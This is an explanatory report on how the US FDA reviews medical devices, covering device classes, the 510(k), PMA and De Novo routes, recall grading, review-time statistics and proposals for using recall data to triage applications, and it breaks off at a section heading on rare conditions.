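# FDA premarket review of medical devices: how applications are evaluated, when advisory panels are consulted, and what public data could guide triage

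## How US law decides how closely a medical device is examined

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Some devices can go on sale without FDA review. For most of the others, the maker has to show that the product is equivalent to one already on the market. For a small group, the maker has to prove that the product itself is safe and effective. The requirement depends mostly on the type of device and the use its maker claims for it. Congress set the main distinctions in 1976, and the FDA has since written regulations covering each type of device. FDA staff review the applications. Panels of outside experts advise on only a few of them; their advice does not bind the FDA, and they have no part in choosing which applications get a full evaluation.

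### What counts as a device

The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device broadly, as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or similar article meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. (An in vitro reagent is a chemical for testing samples outside the body.) Unlike a drug, a device does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolized.

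Medical devices range from tongue depressors and bedpans to programmable pacemakers, according to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. They also include blood glucose meters, medical X-ray machines, and software that does a medical job without its own hardware, though Congress has excluded some software functions. The FDA regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, an overview written for Congress (Sarata, 2023).

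The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) does most of the work of reviewing medical devices. The agency formed it in 1982 by merging its device and radiation units.

### The 1976 Amendments and the three device classes

Before 1976 the FDA could act against adulterated or misbranded devices, but no general law required companies to submit new devices to the agency before selling them. Drug makers, by contrast, had needed FDA approval for both safety and effectiveness since 1962. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026), a retrospective by CDRH's director, traces the change to a message President Nixon sent Congress in October 1969 asking for minimum standards for devices. A government committee under the cardiologist Theodore Cooper then studied the issue. Reports of harm from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, added pressure, and after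 several years of hearings Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

The Cooper Committee had proposed sorting devices by how much regulation each kind needed, as the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) recounts. Congress took up the idea, but it also had to deal with the products already on sale, as any law that requires approval before sale must, according to a talk by former FDA chief counsel Peter Barton Hutt at the workshop behind that volume. Congress told the FDA to sort the existing types of device into three classes, with recommendations from expert panels. Any device new after May 28, 1976 would start in the top class unless it was substantially equivalent to a device of a type already on the market, or of a newer type that the FDA had since put in a lower class.

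The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sets out controls that increase across the three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only "general controls": the maker registers with the FDA, lists its products, follows good manufacturing practice and labels the device properly. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need more, and enough is known about them for the FDA to write "special controls", which can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III devices, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval. A device belongs in this class if nobody can yet show that either set of controls would be enough, and if it also supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

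A device's class depends on both how dangerous it is and how much the FDA knows about keeping that type of device safe, so a harmless but entirely new device can be placed in class III by default. An FDA consumer page lists 47% of devices as class I, 43% as class II and 10% as class III, but these figures date from 2008 or earlier and are only a rough guide.

### The routes to market

Many simple devices, including most class I types and some class II types, are exempt. The maker can sell them without a premarket application but still has to register and list them. One FDA page puts the exempt share of class I types at 74%, and another puts it at 95%. The list of exemptions is still growing. *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*, a news item from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), covers a recent batch.

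The usual route for a device that is not exempt is the 510(k), a premarket notification named after a section of the governing act. The applicant argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective, or raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new one.

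If a new device of low to moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put it in class I or II. A device classified this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. Congress created this route in 1997, but until 2012 an applicant could use it only after the FDA had refused a 510(k) for the device.

Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. However, a new version of a class III device type that was on the market before 1976 can still go through a 510(k) if the FDA has never called for PMAs for that type. The humanitarian device exemption (HDE) is a separate route for class III devices meant for rare conditions, currently those affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States.

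In 2022, the FDA issued over 3,000 510(k) clearances, while fewer than 200 devices went through PMA, De Novo and HDE combined, according to *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024), which proposes an algorithm for sorting 510(k) applications.

### One device, several routes

A company that has developed a soft contact lens starts by looking up the FDA regulation for that type of device, *Soft (hydrophilic) contact lens*, in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations. The regulation describes a lens made of water-absorbing polymer that sits on the cornea. It places the lens in class II if it is for daily wear only and in class III if it is for extended wear, which in practice means sleeping in it.

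If the company chooses daily wear, it needs a 510(k), so it picks a daily-wear lens already on the market as its predicate and compares the two. As a shortcut, FDA guidance also lets makers of these lenses show that a lens meets performance criteria the agency has set, instead of testing it against a predicate. Companies have often used the 510(k) for these lenses. The FDA's *TPLC* database, which gathers the agency's records by type of device, lists eight findings of substantial equivalence for the manufacturer Alcon alone.

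If the company wants to sell the lens for extended wear, it needs a PMA, because that claim on the label moves the lens into the top class even if the polymer is the same. If the lens does something no marketed lens does and has no predicate, the company could request De Novo classification, provided the risks are low to moderate and the FDA can work out controls for them.

### Who decides how much review an application gets

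No single person or body decides this, and much of the sorting happens before an application exists.

How closely a device is examined depends first on its classification regulation. The FDA has classified about 1,700 generic types of device, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*, and the class and any exemption for each type are public. Ordinary elastic bandages, for example, are exempt, so their makers need no application or review. The FDA can move a type to another class when new information comes in, but it must first publish a proposal, hold a meeting of an expert panel and consider public comments. Outside experts therefore have a say in how the FDA classifies types of device, which is different from screening applications. The FDA also uses the word "panels" for the 16 medical specialties under which it groups the 1,700 types.

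The applicant also has considerable influence over how closely its device is examined. It writes the intended use, and for a 510(k) the law requires the FDA to judge intended use from the proposed label. A lens labeled for daily wear is reviewed as a daily-wear lens, even if some buyers will wear it overnight. However, if CDRH's director finds that an unlabeled use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, the director can require a statement about it on the label. The applicant also chooses the predicate. It must name at least one and may name several, but as Zhalechian and colleagues point out, it does not have to identify every device that would qualify. It cannot use a device that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. If a company files a De Novo request when a suitable predicate exists, the FDA can decline it.

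Once the application arrives, FDA staff check whether it is complete enough to accept. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* calls this an administrative review and distinguishes it from the substantive review that follows. An incomplete application goes no further until the applicant fixes it. A complete one passes this check regardless of how risky the device is.

After that, FDA staff decide how closely to examine the device. Every application they accept gets a substantive review, but the amount of evidence they ask for varies. For a 510(k) with new technology, the statute calls for clinical or scientific data "if deemed necessary" by the government (in practice, the FDA's reviewers) or by an accredited outside reviewer for the device types where Congress allows one. Under the same statute, staff may request only the minimum information that would support a decision, and they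 must consider the least burdensome way of getting it. The request must also bear on whether the device is equivalent to its predicate, so a reviewer cannot order a trial based only on a general concern about the device.

The FDA consults advisory panels only after all this, and rarely. Its Medical Devices Advisory Committee has 18 panels of outside experts. When a panel considers a device, the FDA reviews the panel's recommendations and makes the final decision. If it disagrees with the panel, it must explain why in writing.

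This matters for reading the research on triage, which means sorting applications by how much review each should get. Zhalechian and colleagues propose deferring hard cases to the FDA's "committees" for in-depth evaluation. The proposal makes sense only if "committees" refers to the FDA's own review teams, because they do the in-depth evaluation of 510(k)s. A reader could mistake the committees for the advisory panels, which would mean outside experts examining hundreds of devices a year.

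### What a recall is

The same research measures safety by recalls, a term the FDA uses more broadly than people do in everyday speech. A company recalls a device when it corrects or removes a marketed product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces. A removal takes the device away from where people use or sell it, while a correction addresses the problem there and can be as small as a new label or a changed setting. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, a company can recall an artificial hip without any patient having it taken out. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one but has seldom done so.

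The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* does not count market withdrawals or stock recoveries as recalls. A market withdrawal involves a minor violation or none, and a stock recovery involves a product that never left the company's control.

The FDA grades each recall by how much harm the product could do. The grades use the same numerals as the device classes but in reverse order, so Class I is the most serious recall grade but the lowest-risk device class.

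| Numeral | As a device class | As a recall class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest risk; general controls are enough | Most serious; a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Moderate risk; special controls as well | Temporary or reversible harm possible, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Highest risk; premarket approval | Least serious; harm unlikely |

Device class and recall class are independent. A pacemaker is a class III device, but a trivial labeling error on one could lead to a Class III recall, while a battery that might fail without warning could lead to a Class I recall. The FDA assigns a device class to a whole type of device, usually years before any recall, and a recall class to a single fault. Companies must report corrections and removals to the FDA when there is a risk to health, which covers the two more serious grades, Class I and Class II. For Class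 III recalls they need only keep their own records, so public counts probably miss some of them.

### Why anyone discusses triage

The FDA reviews thousands of 510(k)s each year. Since 2002, device companies have paid fees toward the cost of review, and in return the agency commits to performance goals. Congress renews this arrangement every five years in laws known as the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA). The goal for a 510(k) is a decision within 90 days, not counting time on hold while the applicant answers questions. Staffing has also been a strain. RAPS's *Tarver*, a report from a 2026 industry conference, describes CDRH officials as focused on restaffing after layoffs the year before.

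Some devices that pass review later turn out to have problems. Zhalechian and colleagues assembled data on over 31,000 submissions from 2008 to 2020, and the recall rate was 10.3%. If the FDA could tell at submission which devices were most likely to be recalled, reviewers could spend more of their 90 days on those and less on the rest.

The class system sorts devices by risk, but it does so by type, so two lenses under the same regulation start out with the same class and the same route, whatever the record of their predicates. Proposals for triage try to use that record, including past recalls. How much this would help depends on what the recalls were for. Some recalls are for faults visible in an application, such as a design that differs from its predicate in a way the testing did not cover. Others are for faults that a longer review would probably not have caught, such as one bad lot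 made three years after clearance.

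## How a 510(k) application is reviewed, from receipt to decision

FDA staff check that a 510(k) is complete, review its substance, and usually pause the review once to send the company a list of questions. They aim to decide 95% of applications within 90 days, excluding the time the company spends answering. The average is nearly five months when that time is included.

### Advice before applying

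Before applying, a company can use an optional pre-submission to ask the FDA questions, such as which tests the agency will expect. The FDA replies in writing and may also hold a meeting. The agency's draft *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* proposes response targets for the next fee period. The FDA would answer 90% of pre-submissions within 70 days or five days before the meeting, whichever is sooner. This target would cover up to 5,000 pre-submissions a year. The agency would answer narrower follow-up questions in writing within 45 days.

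The FDA intends to stand by this advice as long as the later application matches what the company described and no new information bears on safety or effectiveness. A reviewer needs a manager's agreement to depart from it.

### Receipt and the completeness check

The company uploads its application through an FDA website and pays a user fee. The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* describes what happens next. Staff give each application a number made up of the letter K, two digits for the year and four for its place in that year's sequence, so K220001 was the first of 2022. If the fee or a valid file is missing, they put the application on hold, usually within seven days.

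Since October 1, 2023, applicants have had to use eSTAR, a PDF template, unless the FDA exempts them. The template displays "eSTAR Complete" once the applicant has filled in all the necessary sections. FDA staff scan the file for viruses and run a technical screening, normally within 15 calendar days. If something is missing, they tell the applicant what it is and wait up to 180 days for a complete replacement. For applications exempt from eSTAR, the lead reviewer does an acceptance review against a published checklist, also within 15 days. If the FDA misses that limit, the application goes into full review.

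Far fewer applications now fail the first check. Of the applications the FDA received in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), 20.5% failed, according to its quarterly performance figures to June 30, 2026. The share was 5.4% in fiscal 2024, which began on the day eSTAR became mandatory, and 7.2% in fiscal 2025. In the office that reviews eye, dental and breathing devices, it fell from 44% to under 10% in one year. The template probably explains most of the drop, because applicants can see what they have left out. The technical screening may also be less demanding than the checklist it largely replaced.

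### Who does the review

CDRH has eight review offices, each covering devices for a group of medical fields, such as cardiology or orthopedics. The FDA sends the application to the office for that type of device, and a division within the office assigns a lead reviewer, who deals with the company and can consult specialists from elsewhere in the agency. In a 2022 version of its web page on the process, the FDA lists biomedical engineers, physicians, microbiologists and chemists among the staff who review 510(k)s. For a daily-wear contact lens, a lead reviewer in the ophthalmic office might ask a microbiologist about the sterility tests and a chemist about the polymer.

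For some types of device, the company can instead apply through an outside organization that the FDA has accredited to do the primary review. Congress created this program in 1997. The FDA still makes the final decision, but it leaves these applications out of its quarterly 510(k) figures.

### The test for substantial equivalence

In the substantive review, the lead reviewer works through a fixed series of questions based on the statute. The FDA's main 510(k) guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), explains these questions and includes a flowchart, which the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reprints in its *510k Decision Making Flowchart*.

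| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to 2 | NSE |
| 2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? | Go to 3 | NSE |
| 3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Substantially equivalent | Go to 4 |
| 4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | NSE | Go to 5a |
| 5a. Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go to 5b | NSE |
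| 5b. Do the data demonstrate substantial equivalence? | Substantially equivalent | NSE |

NSE stands for "not substantially equivalent", the decision that refuses a 510(k). FDA staff usually give the company a chance to respond before making that decision.

For question 1, the company can name several predicates if they share an intended use. For example, the maker of a dialysis catheter could compare the part outside the body with one existing catheter and the tip with another. The company cannot use one predicate to match its device's intended use and another, with a different intended use, to match its technology, which the FDA calls a "split predicate". A past recall does not by itself disqualify a predicate, and several research groups have studied how devices with recalled predicates later perform.

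Question 2 is about the device's general purpose, which can stay the same even if the new label names a different condition or group of patients. A plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone has the same intended use as a plate for fractures at the ends, because both hold broken long bones together. But a new indication counts as a new intended use if it raises safety or effectiveness issues that a comparison with the predicate cannot settle. Reviewers examine a change especially closely if it is from adults to children, from hospital to home, or from diagnosing patients to screening healthy people.

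The FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared for ablating (destroying) heart tissue, whose maker wants to label it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The surgeon would have to ablate a maze of lines across the upper chambers of the heart, which adds risks, and only a study of patients would show whether the treatment works. The answer to question 2 is therefore no, even though the technology is similar.

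New devices are rarely identical to their predicates, so many reviews continue past question 3. At question 4, a difference in technology is acceptable if the same safety questions apply to both devices. A knee implant with a new coating can pass because the reviewer has to ask the same questions about both coatings, such as whether they are compatible with the body and whether they affect how the implant attaches to bone. A laser or other electrical tool for dissecting embryos does not pass if its predicate is mechanical, because heat could harm the embryo and the predicate involved no heat.

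The knee implant then goes on to question 5, where the company has to show by testing that the implant is as safe and effective as its predicate. If a hip implant already on the market has the same coating, the company can borrow the test methods used for it. The FDA calls the hip implant a "reference device". A reference device cannot replace the predicate in questions 1 to 4.

Reviewers rely partly on the FDA's earlier judgment that the predicate is safe and effective, and they concentrate on what has changed. A weakness that the new device shares with the predicate may therefore get less attention than a new feature, even if the weakness is more likely to cause a recall.

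### What evidence applicants send

The FDA expects more evidence the more a new device differs from its predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. Every application describes both devices, including their design, materials and energy source, and the FDA recommends comparing them in a table. If the devices are basically alike, a description may be enough.

Where the new device differs from the marketed device it is compared with, the usual next step is bench testing, which means laboratory tests such as measuring how well an implant's coating resists wear. The maker of a home blood glucose meter, for example, compares its readings with those of a laboratory instrument of known accuracy. Many tests follow consensus standards, which are published methods that the FDA recognizes, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge each method from scratch.

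Some applications also need animal or clinical data, typically because bench tests cannot show how the device will perform in patients. The FDA has drafted guidance on when a 510(k) may need clinical data. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists this topic, along with evidence for implants and the choice of predicates. Separate FDA guidance explains how to compare the benefits and risks of a new device with those of its predicate.

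The FDA also changes what it expects from applicants. In 2026 it finalized guidance on human factors studies, which test whether people can use a device safely, and added a human factors section to eSTAR. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) predicts that more companies may have to run these studies, because the subject now comes up in every review. It also advises companies that think they can omit their results to have them ready anyway, since reviewers are likely to ask for them.

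### Special and Abbreviated applications

Most applicants file a Traditional 510(k), with full reports of their tests. There are also shorter forms, although the legal test is the same.

A Special 510(k) is for a company that changes its own marketed device and can test the change with well-established methods. The company sends a summary of its risk analysis and results instead of the full reports, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days. The 2011 draft of the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* included sample summaries for a mechanical change, a new material and a software change. If an application does not qualify, FDA staff put it on hold until the company files the correct type.

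In an Abbreviated 510(k), the company relies on FDA guidance, special controls or recognized standards, and summarizes how its device meets them. The Safety and Performance Based Pathway extends this approach to certain well-understood types of device for which the FDA has published performance criteria. Makers of daily-wear contact lenses, for example, can use it to skip testing against a predicate. The company still has to name a predicate, which the reviewer uses to check the intended use and whether the technology raises different questions.

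The FDA went ahead with this pathway despite industry objections, according to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*. It released four draft guidances for candidate device types at the same time, according to Citeline's *It's Raining Guidance Docs*.

### Questions to the company, and the hold

The lead reviewer should contact the company about the substance of the application within 60 calendar days of receiving it. The FDA calls this the substantive interaction. If the reviewer finds no problems, it can be the clearance letter itself. If the remaining problems are small, the reviewer tells the company that they can settle them through interactive review, by phone and email, while the review continues. If they are larger, the reviewer sends an additional-information request, also known as a deficiency letter, and puts the application on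 hold. (The FDA shortens this to "AI request", which has nothing to do with artificial intelligence.)

Most applications go on hold while the FDA waits for the company to respond. Of the applications received in fiscal 2025 that now have a decision, about 60% were on hold for at least 18 days.

The FDA's draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 include rules for deficiency letters. The reviewer must complete the review before sending one, list every deficiency and explain the basis for each. A supervisor then checks that the questions are relevant to substantial equivalence. After the company replies, the reviewer can raise further problems only if they come from the reply, or if they are new, important and missing from the first letter, and a manager agrees to raise them. A warning that a device is likely to be recalled would therefore be most useful before the letter goes out, while the reviewer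 is still free to decide what to ask.

The company has 180 calendar days from the date of the request to send a complete answer, and the FDA grants no extensions. Under the FDA's (2022) guidance on the review clock, an answer that skips a question does not end the hold, and the 180 days still run from the original request. If no complete answer arrives in time, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn, which it calls a "deletion", and the company can try again only with a new 510(k).

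### How the FDA counts 90 days

The FDA measures its 90-day goal in FDA days, the calendar days on which an accepted application is under review at the agency. The count starts on the day the FDA receives a complete application, so it includes the days spent on technical screening. It pauses when the reviewer sends an additional-information request and resumes when a complete answer arrives. Total time to decision also includes the days on hold.

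In this invented example, the FDA meets its goal but the company waits more than five months:

| Date in 2026 | What happens | FDA days | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The FDA receives the application | 0 | 0 |
| March 16 | The application passes technical screening | 14 | 14 |
| April 29 | The reviewer requests additional information; the hold begins | 58 | 58 |
| July 6 | The company sends a complete answer; the hold ends | 58 | 126 |
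| August 5 | The FDA clears the device | 88 | 156 |

If the company had used its full 180 days and answered on October 26, the FDA could still have met the goal by deciding as late as November 27, which was 270 days after it received the application.

Real applications take about as long as the one in the example. For those received in fiscal 2025, decisions took an average of 141 days, including 76 FDA days and 66 days of the company's time. A fifth took 237 days or more. The FDA and the industry share a separate goal for average total time, which they missed for fiscal 2024, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*.

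About 40% of the fiscal 2025 decisions came between FDA days 85 and 90. Reviewers seem to work to the deadline, so the number of FDA days is a poor guide to how much work an application needed. Finding out whether triage saved effort would require records of the hours staff spent on each application.

### The decision

After the review, a manager signs off on the decision and the FDA emails the decision letter to the company. If staff have not decided by FDA day 100, they must tell the company in writing what is delaying the decision and when they expect to finish. The company cannot sell the device until the FDA clears it, even if the FDA misses its deadline.

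A cleared device goes into the same class as its predicate. The FDA adds new clearances to its public database every week. Once a month it posts the accompanying documents, including the indications for use and usually a summary of the evidence.

After an NSE decision, the company cannot sell the device in the United States. FDA can issue an NSE decision only on the grounds in the flowchart (no valid predicate, a new intended use, technology that raises different questions, or inadequate data), so it cannot base one on a high predicted risk of recall.

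The company's options depend on the reason for the NSE decision. If its data were inadequate, it can run more tests and file a new 510(k) that explains how it addressed each problem. If the device has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, better data will not make it equivalent, and the device is automatically in class III. The company can then request De Novo classification, which the FDA usually recommends in the NSE letter when it thinks the device may qualify. Otherwise the company needs a PMA or, in some cases, a humanitarian device exemption. A company that disagrees with the decision can also ask a more senior FDA official to review it.

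Most not substantially equivalent (NSE) decisions probably result from inadequate data or the lack of a predicate. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA cited a 2011 audit in which a new intended use accounted for only about 10% of NSE decisions, and said that staff rarely refuse a device because its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

### How many applications succeed

The FDA clears more than four in five of the 510(k)s it accepts for review. The table shows the status, as of June 30, 2026, of applications from the three most recent complete fiscal years. Shares are calculated from all accepted applications.

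| Fiscal year received | Accepted | Cleared | NSE | Withdrawn by the company | Deleted for lack of an answer | Other or pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,684 | 3,108 (84.4%) | 148 (4.0%) | 225 (6.1%) | 194 (5.3%) | 9 |
| 2024 | 3,462 | 2,886 (83.4%) | 141 (4.1%) | 230 (6.6%) | 195 (5.6%) | 10 |
| 2025 | 3,867 | 3,234 (83.6%) | 143 (3.7%) | 229 (5.9%) | 157 (4.1%) | 104 |

The FDA reports higher rates because it divides by the number of decisions, which excludes withdrawn and deleted applications. On that basis, it cleared 95.8% of the fiscal 2025 applications and found 4.2% NSE. The often-quoted NSE rate of about 5% comes from a 2011 CDRH analysis, but it is close to the recent rates.

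Fiscal 2026 figures can't yet be compared fairly with those for earlier years, because quick, straightforward cases get decisions first. By the end of June 2026, the FDA had cleared 98.7% of the fiscal 2026 applications it had decided. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2025), with data to September 30, 2025, gives an NSE rate of 2.2% and an average total time of 105 days for fiscal 2025 applications. Nine months later, with most of the slower cases decided, the rate had risen to 4.2% and the average to 141 days.

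The NSE rate also understates how many applications fail. Companies withdrew or abandoned 425 of the applications received in fiscal 2024, three times the number that the FDA found NSE. Some of these would probably have been found NSE. According to the device industry's trade association, AdvaMed (2021), the FDA may suggest that a company withdraw an application the agency cannot clear, so that the contents stay confidential. Other applications may have ended for commercial reasons, or because the company needed more than 180 days to run a test and planned to file again. The published counts do not separate these cases.

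## How high-risk and new kinds of device are evaluated

A device that does not qualify for a 510(k) needs its own evidence. The evidence for a high-risk device that needs premarket approval (PMA) usually includes a clinical trial. Laboratory tests are sometimes enough for a new kind of device on the De Novo route.

### The standard for premarket approval

To approve a PMA, the FDA needs "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under federal regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as labeled. A heart implant that occasionally causes strokes could meet this standard if the disease it treats is dangerous enough. A device is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for.

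The main evidence is usually a clinical trial, along with laboratory tests and often animal tests. The trial can take place outside the United States. Companies can also use reports of significant human experience with a marketed device, according to AdvaMed (2023).

Before starting a trial, a company can ask the FDA for a "determination meeting" about the evidence it will need to show effectiveness. The agency replies in writing within 30 days of the meeting. According to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*, the reply binds the agency unless following it would be contrary to public health. The FDA has more freedom to depart from its ordinary pre-submission advice.

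### From filing to decision

A PMA must pass two checks before in-depth review. Within 15 calendar days of receiving it, FDA staff tell the company whether anything is missing. Within 45 days of receipt, they decide whether to "file" the application, which means accepting it for in-depth review. The filing check includes a limited look at the science, and staff can refuse to file a PMA if the data are unclear or could not withstand rigorous scrutiny. They can also refuse if the application contains a false statement, or if the company has a 510(k) pending for the same device. The company can ask the head of the review office to reconsider, but only based on what is already in the application.

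If the PMA passes the 45-day check, its filing date is normally the day the FDA received it, so the check uses up part of the review time. Specialists then examine the evidence in their own fields. For an implant, a toxicologist might study the materials, an engineer the resistance to wear and a statistician the trial results. The FDA can also inspect the factory and audit the trial data. A 510(k) review normally involves no factory inspection, so a PMA review is more likely to catch manufacturing problems before the device goes on sale.

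The FDA's first substantive response is due within 90 days of the filing date, according to its *Types of Communication During the Review of Medical Device Submissions* (2014). If staff find serious problems, they send a major deficiency letter, which stops the FDA's clock and gives the company 180 days to answer, as in a 510(k) review. The company can also ask for a meeting, held by about day 100, to discuss progress.

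When a company sends major new data that the FDA did not ask for, the agency gets more time to review the application. Under the FDA's draft commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, data arriving on FDA day 60, before the first substantive response, would add 60 days to the deadline. After that response, the extension would be 75% of the time since filing, so data arriving 120 days after filing would add 90 days. The agency wants companies to submit complete applications at the start.

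The eCFR's *§ 814.44 Procedures for review of a PMA* generally gives the FDA 180 days from filing to decide. The user-fee goal is a decision within 180 FDA days, or 320 if the agency consults an advisory panel. ProVerum's stent for men with enlarged prostates did not go to a panel. The FDA approved it on December 9, 2025, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), and the application's number shows that it dates from the same year.

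The FDA can approve the device, deny approval or send one of two letters. An "approvable" letter means the FDA expects to approve the device once the company meets specific conditions, such as passing a factory inspection or finishing the label. A "not approvable" letter describes more serious deficiencies and, where practical, how to fix them. In either case the company can amend its application, withdraw it or ask for an administrative review. The FDA denies approval only after sending one of these letters, so a company usually gets a chance to fix its application. An approvable letter counts as a decision for the 180-day goal, so the FDA can meet it before the device is ready for sale.

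### Conditions after approval

Every company with an approved PMA must send the FDA annual reports and adverse event reports, and must apply for approval of certain changes. The FDA can add other conditions, such as limiting who may prescribe the device, requiring training for its users or ordering a further study.

Post-approval studies can answer questions that the original trial was too short or too small to settle. For example, the FDA's public list of required studies includes one for Allurion's gastric balloon, dated February 20, 2026 and marked "Study Pending". The FDA can withdraw a device's approval if the company does not meet a post-approval requirement.

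### Changes to an approved device

A company that wants to change an approved device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness usually files a supplement to its PMA. The supplement needs only the information that supports the change. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes the main types:

| Type | Used for | Evidence and review |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance | Substantial clinical data and a full PMA review, sometimes with an advisory panel |
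| 180-day supplement | A significant change in materials, design, software or labeling | Usually only new laboratory or animal tests |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change to design, software, sterilization or labeling | FDA staff and the company review it together in a meeting or similar forum |
| Special supplement | A labeling or manufacturing change that makes the device safer | The company can make the change once the FDA confirms that it qualifies, before approval |
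| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing methods | The company can make the change after 30 days unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate |

Most significant changes need no new trial because the original clinical data should still apply. If a company replaces a pacemaker's battery, for instance, laboratory tests may be enough to show that the new battery works, and the evidence that pacing helps patients still holds. The reasoning is similar to that behind a 510(k), except that here the starting point is a device the FDA has already found safe and effective.

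Supplements can accumulate over many years. Medtronic's Infuse spinal implant has a PMA number from 2000, and the FDA approved supplement 96 in February 2026. A device may therefore differ considerably from the version tested in its original trial, even if each change was small. The FDA can require a new PMA if a design change is large enough to create a new generation of the device.

A new use normally requires more evidence than a new component. The FDA approved Terumo's Misago stent in 2015 for an artery in the thigh. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED)* (2026) covers a supplement, approved in July 2026, for using the stent in the iliac arteries, in the pelvis.

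Moving production to another factory can also require a supplement. When deciding whether to inspect the new site first, FDA staff consider past inspections and relevant recalls and adverse events. So recall records already help the FDA decide when to inspect during premarket review, although staff weigh them case by case, without a statistical model.

### De Novo requests

New types of device start in class III by default. In a De Novo request, the company argues that its device belongs in class I or II because general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. The company cannot use this route if the FDA has already classified that type of device or approved a PMA for one. In those cases, someone would have to ask the agency to reclassify the whole type.

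The company proposes class I or class II, lists the known risks and explains how to control each one. For example, it might propose sterility testing to control a risk of infection, or clearer labeling to control a risk of misuse. The company must also show that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Many De Novo devices need clinical data, according to AdvaMed (2021), though laboratory tests are enough for some.

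For a De Novo request, the technical screening and the 180-day hold for questions work the same way as for a 510(k). The eSTAR template became mandatory for most De Novo requests on October 1, 2025. During the review, FDA staff also search for an existing device of the same type, because one could make the request ineligible. The FDA can ask to inspect the factory, and if the company refuses, the FDA treats the request as withdrawn.

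The FDA has 120 days by law to decide a De Novo request, according to its *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021). Its user-fee goal is longer, at 150 FDA days. The agency currently has to meet that goal for 70% of requests, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, and the draft commitments would raise the share to 90%.

If the FDA grants the request, the company can start selling the device immediately. The agency also creates a regulation for the new type, including any special controls. Unless the type is exempt, the next company can file a 510(k) using the first device as its predicate. Helius Medical's PoNS, a portable nerve stimulator, received a De Novo grant in March 2021 and a 510(k) clearance in May 2026.

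The FDA declines a De Novo request if the controls are inadequate, the data are insufficient or the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The device then stays in class III, and the company can collect more evidence for another request or file a PMA. At a 2024 conference covered by RAPS, the consultant Allison Komiyama cited a figure from the head of the FDA's De Novo program that only about 50% to 60% of requests succeed, well below the share of 510(k)s that are cleared. Komiyama had appealed three refusals, and the FDA reopened and granted all three requests after changes to the labeling and post-marketing controls. Some refusals therefore seem to concern problems that the company and the agency could have settled during the review.

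The draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 include two changes that might help. The company would present its device to the FDA at an introductory meeting within the first 30 FDA days, unless both sides agreed to cancel it. Before declining a request, the agency could also send a "not grantable" letter, modeled on the not approvable letter for PMAs. The FDA would then aim to make a final decision within 75 days of the company's response, and no later than 90. FDA official Barb Marsden said the letter would give applicants "another bite at the apple" (Craven 2026, *MedCon*). The changes were still proposals in October 2026, according to RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes*, and the FDA plans to send the package to Congress by January 15, 2027.

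### Rare conditions and breakthrough devices

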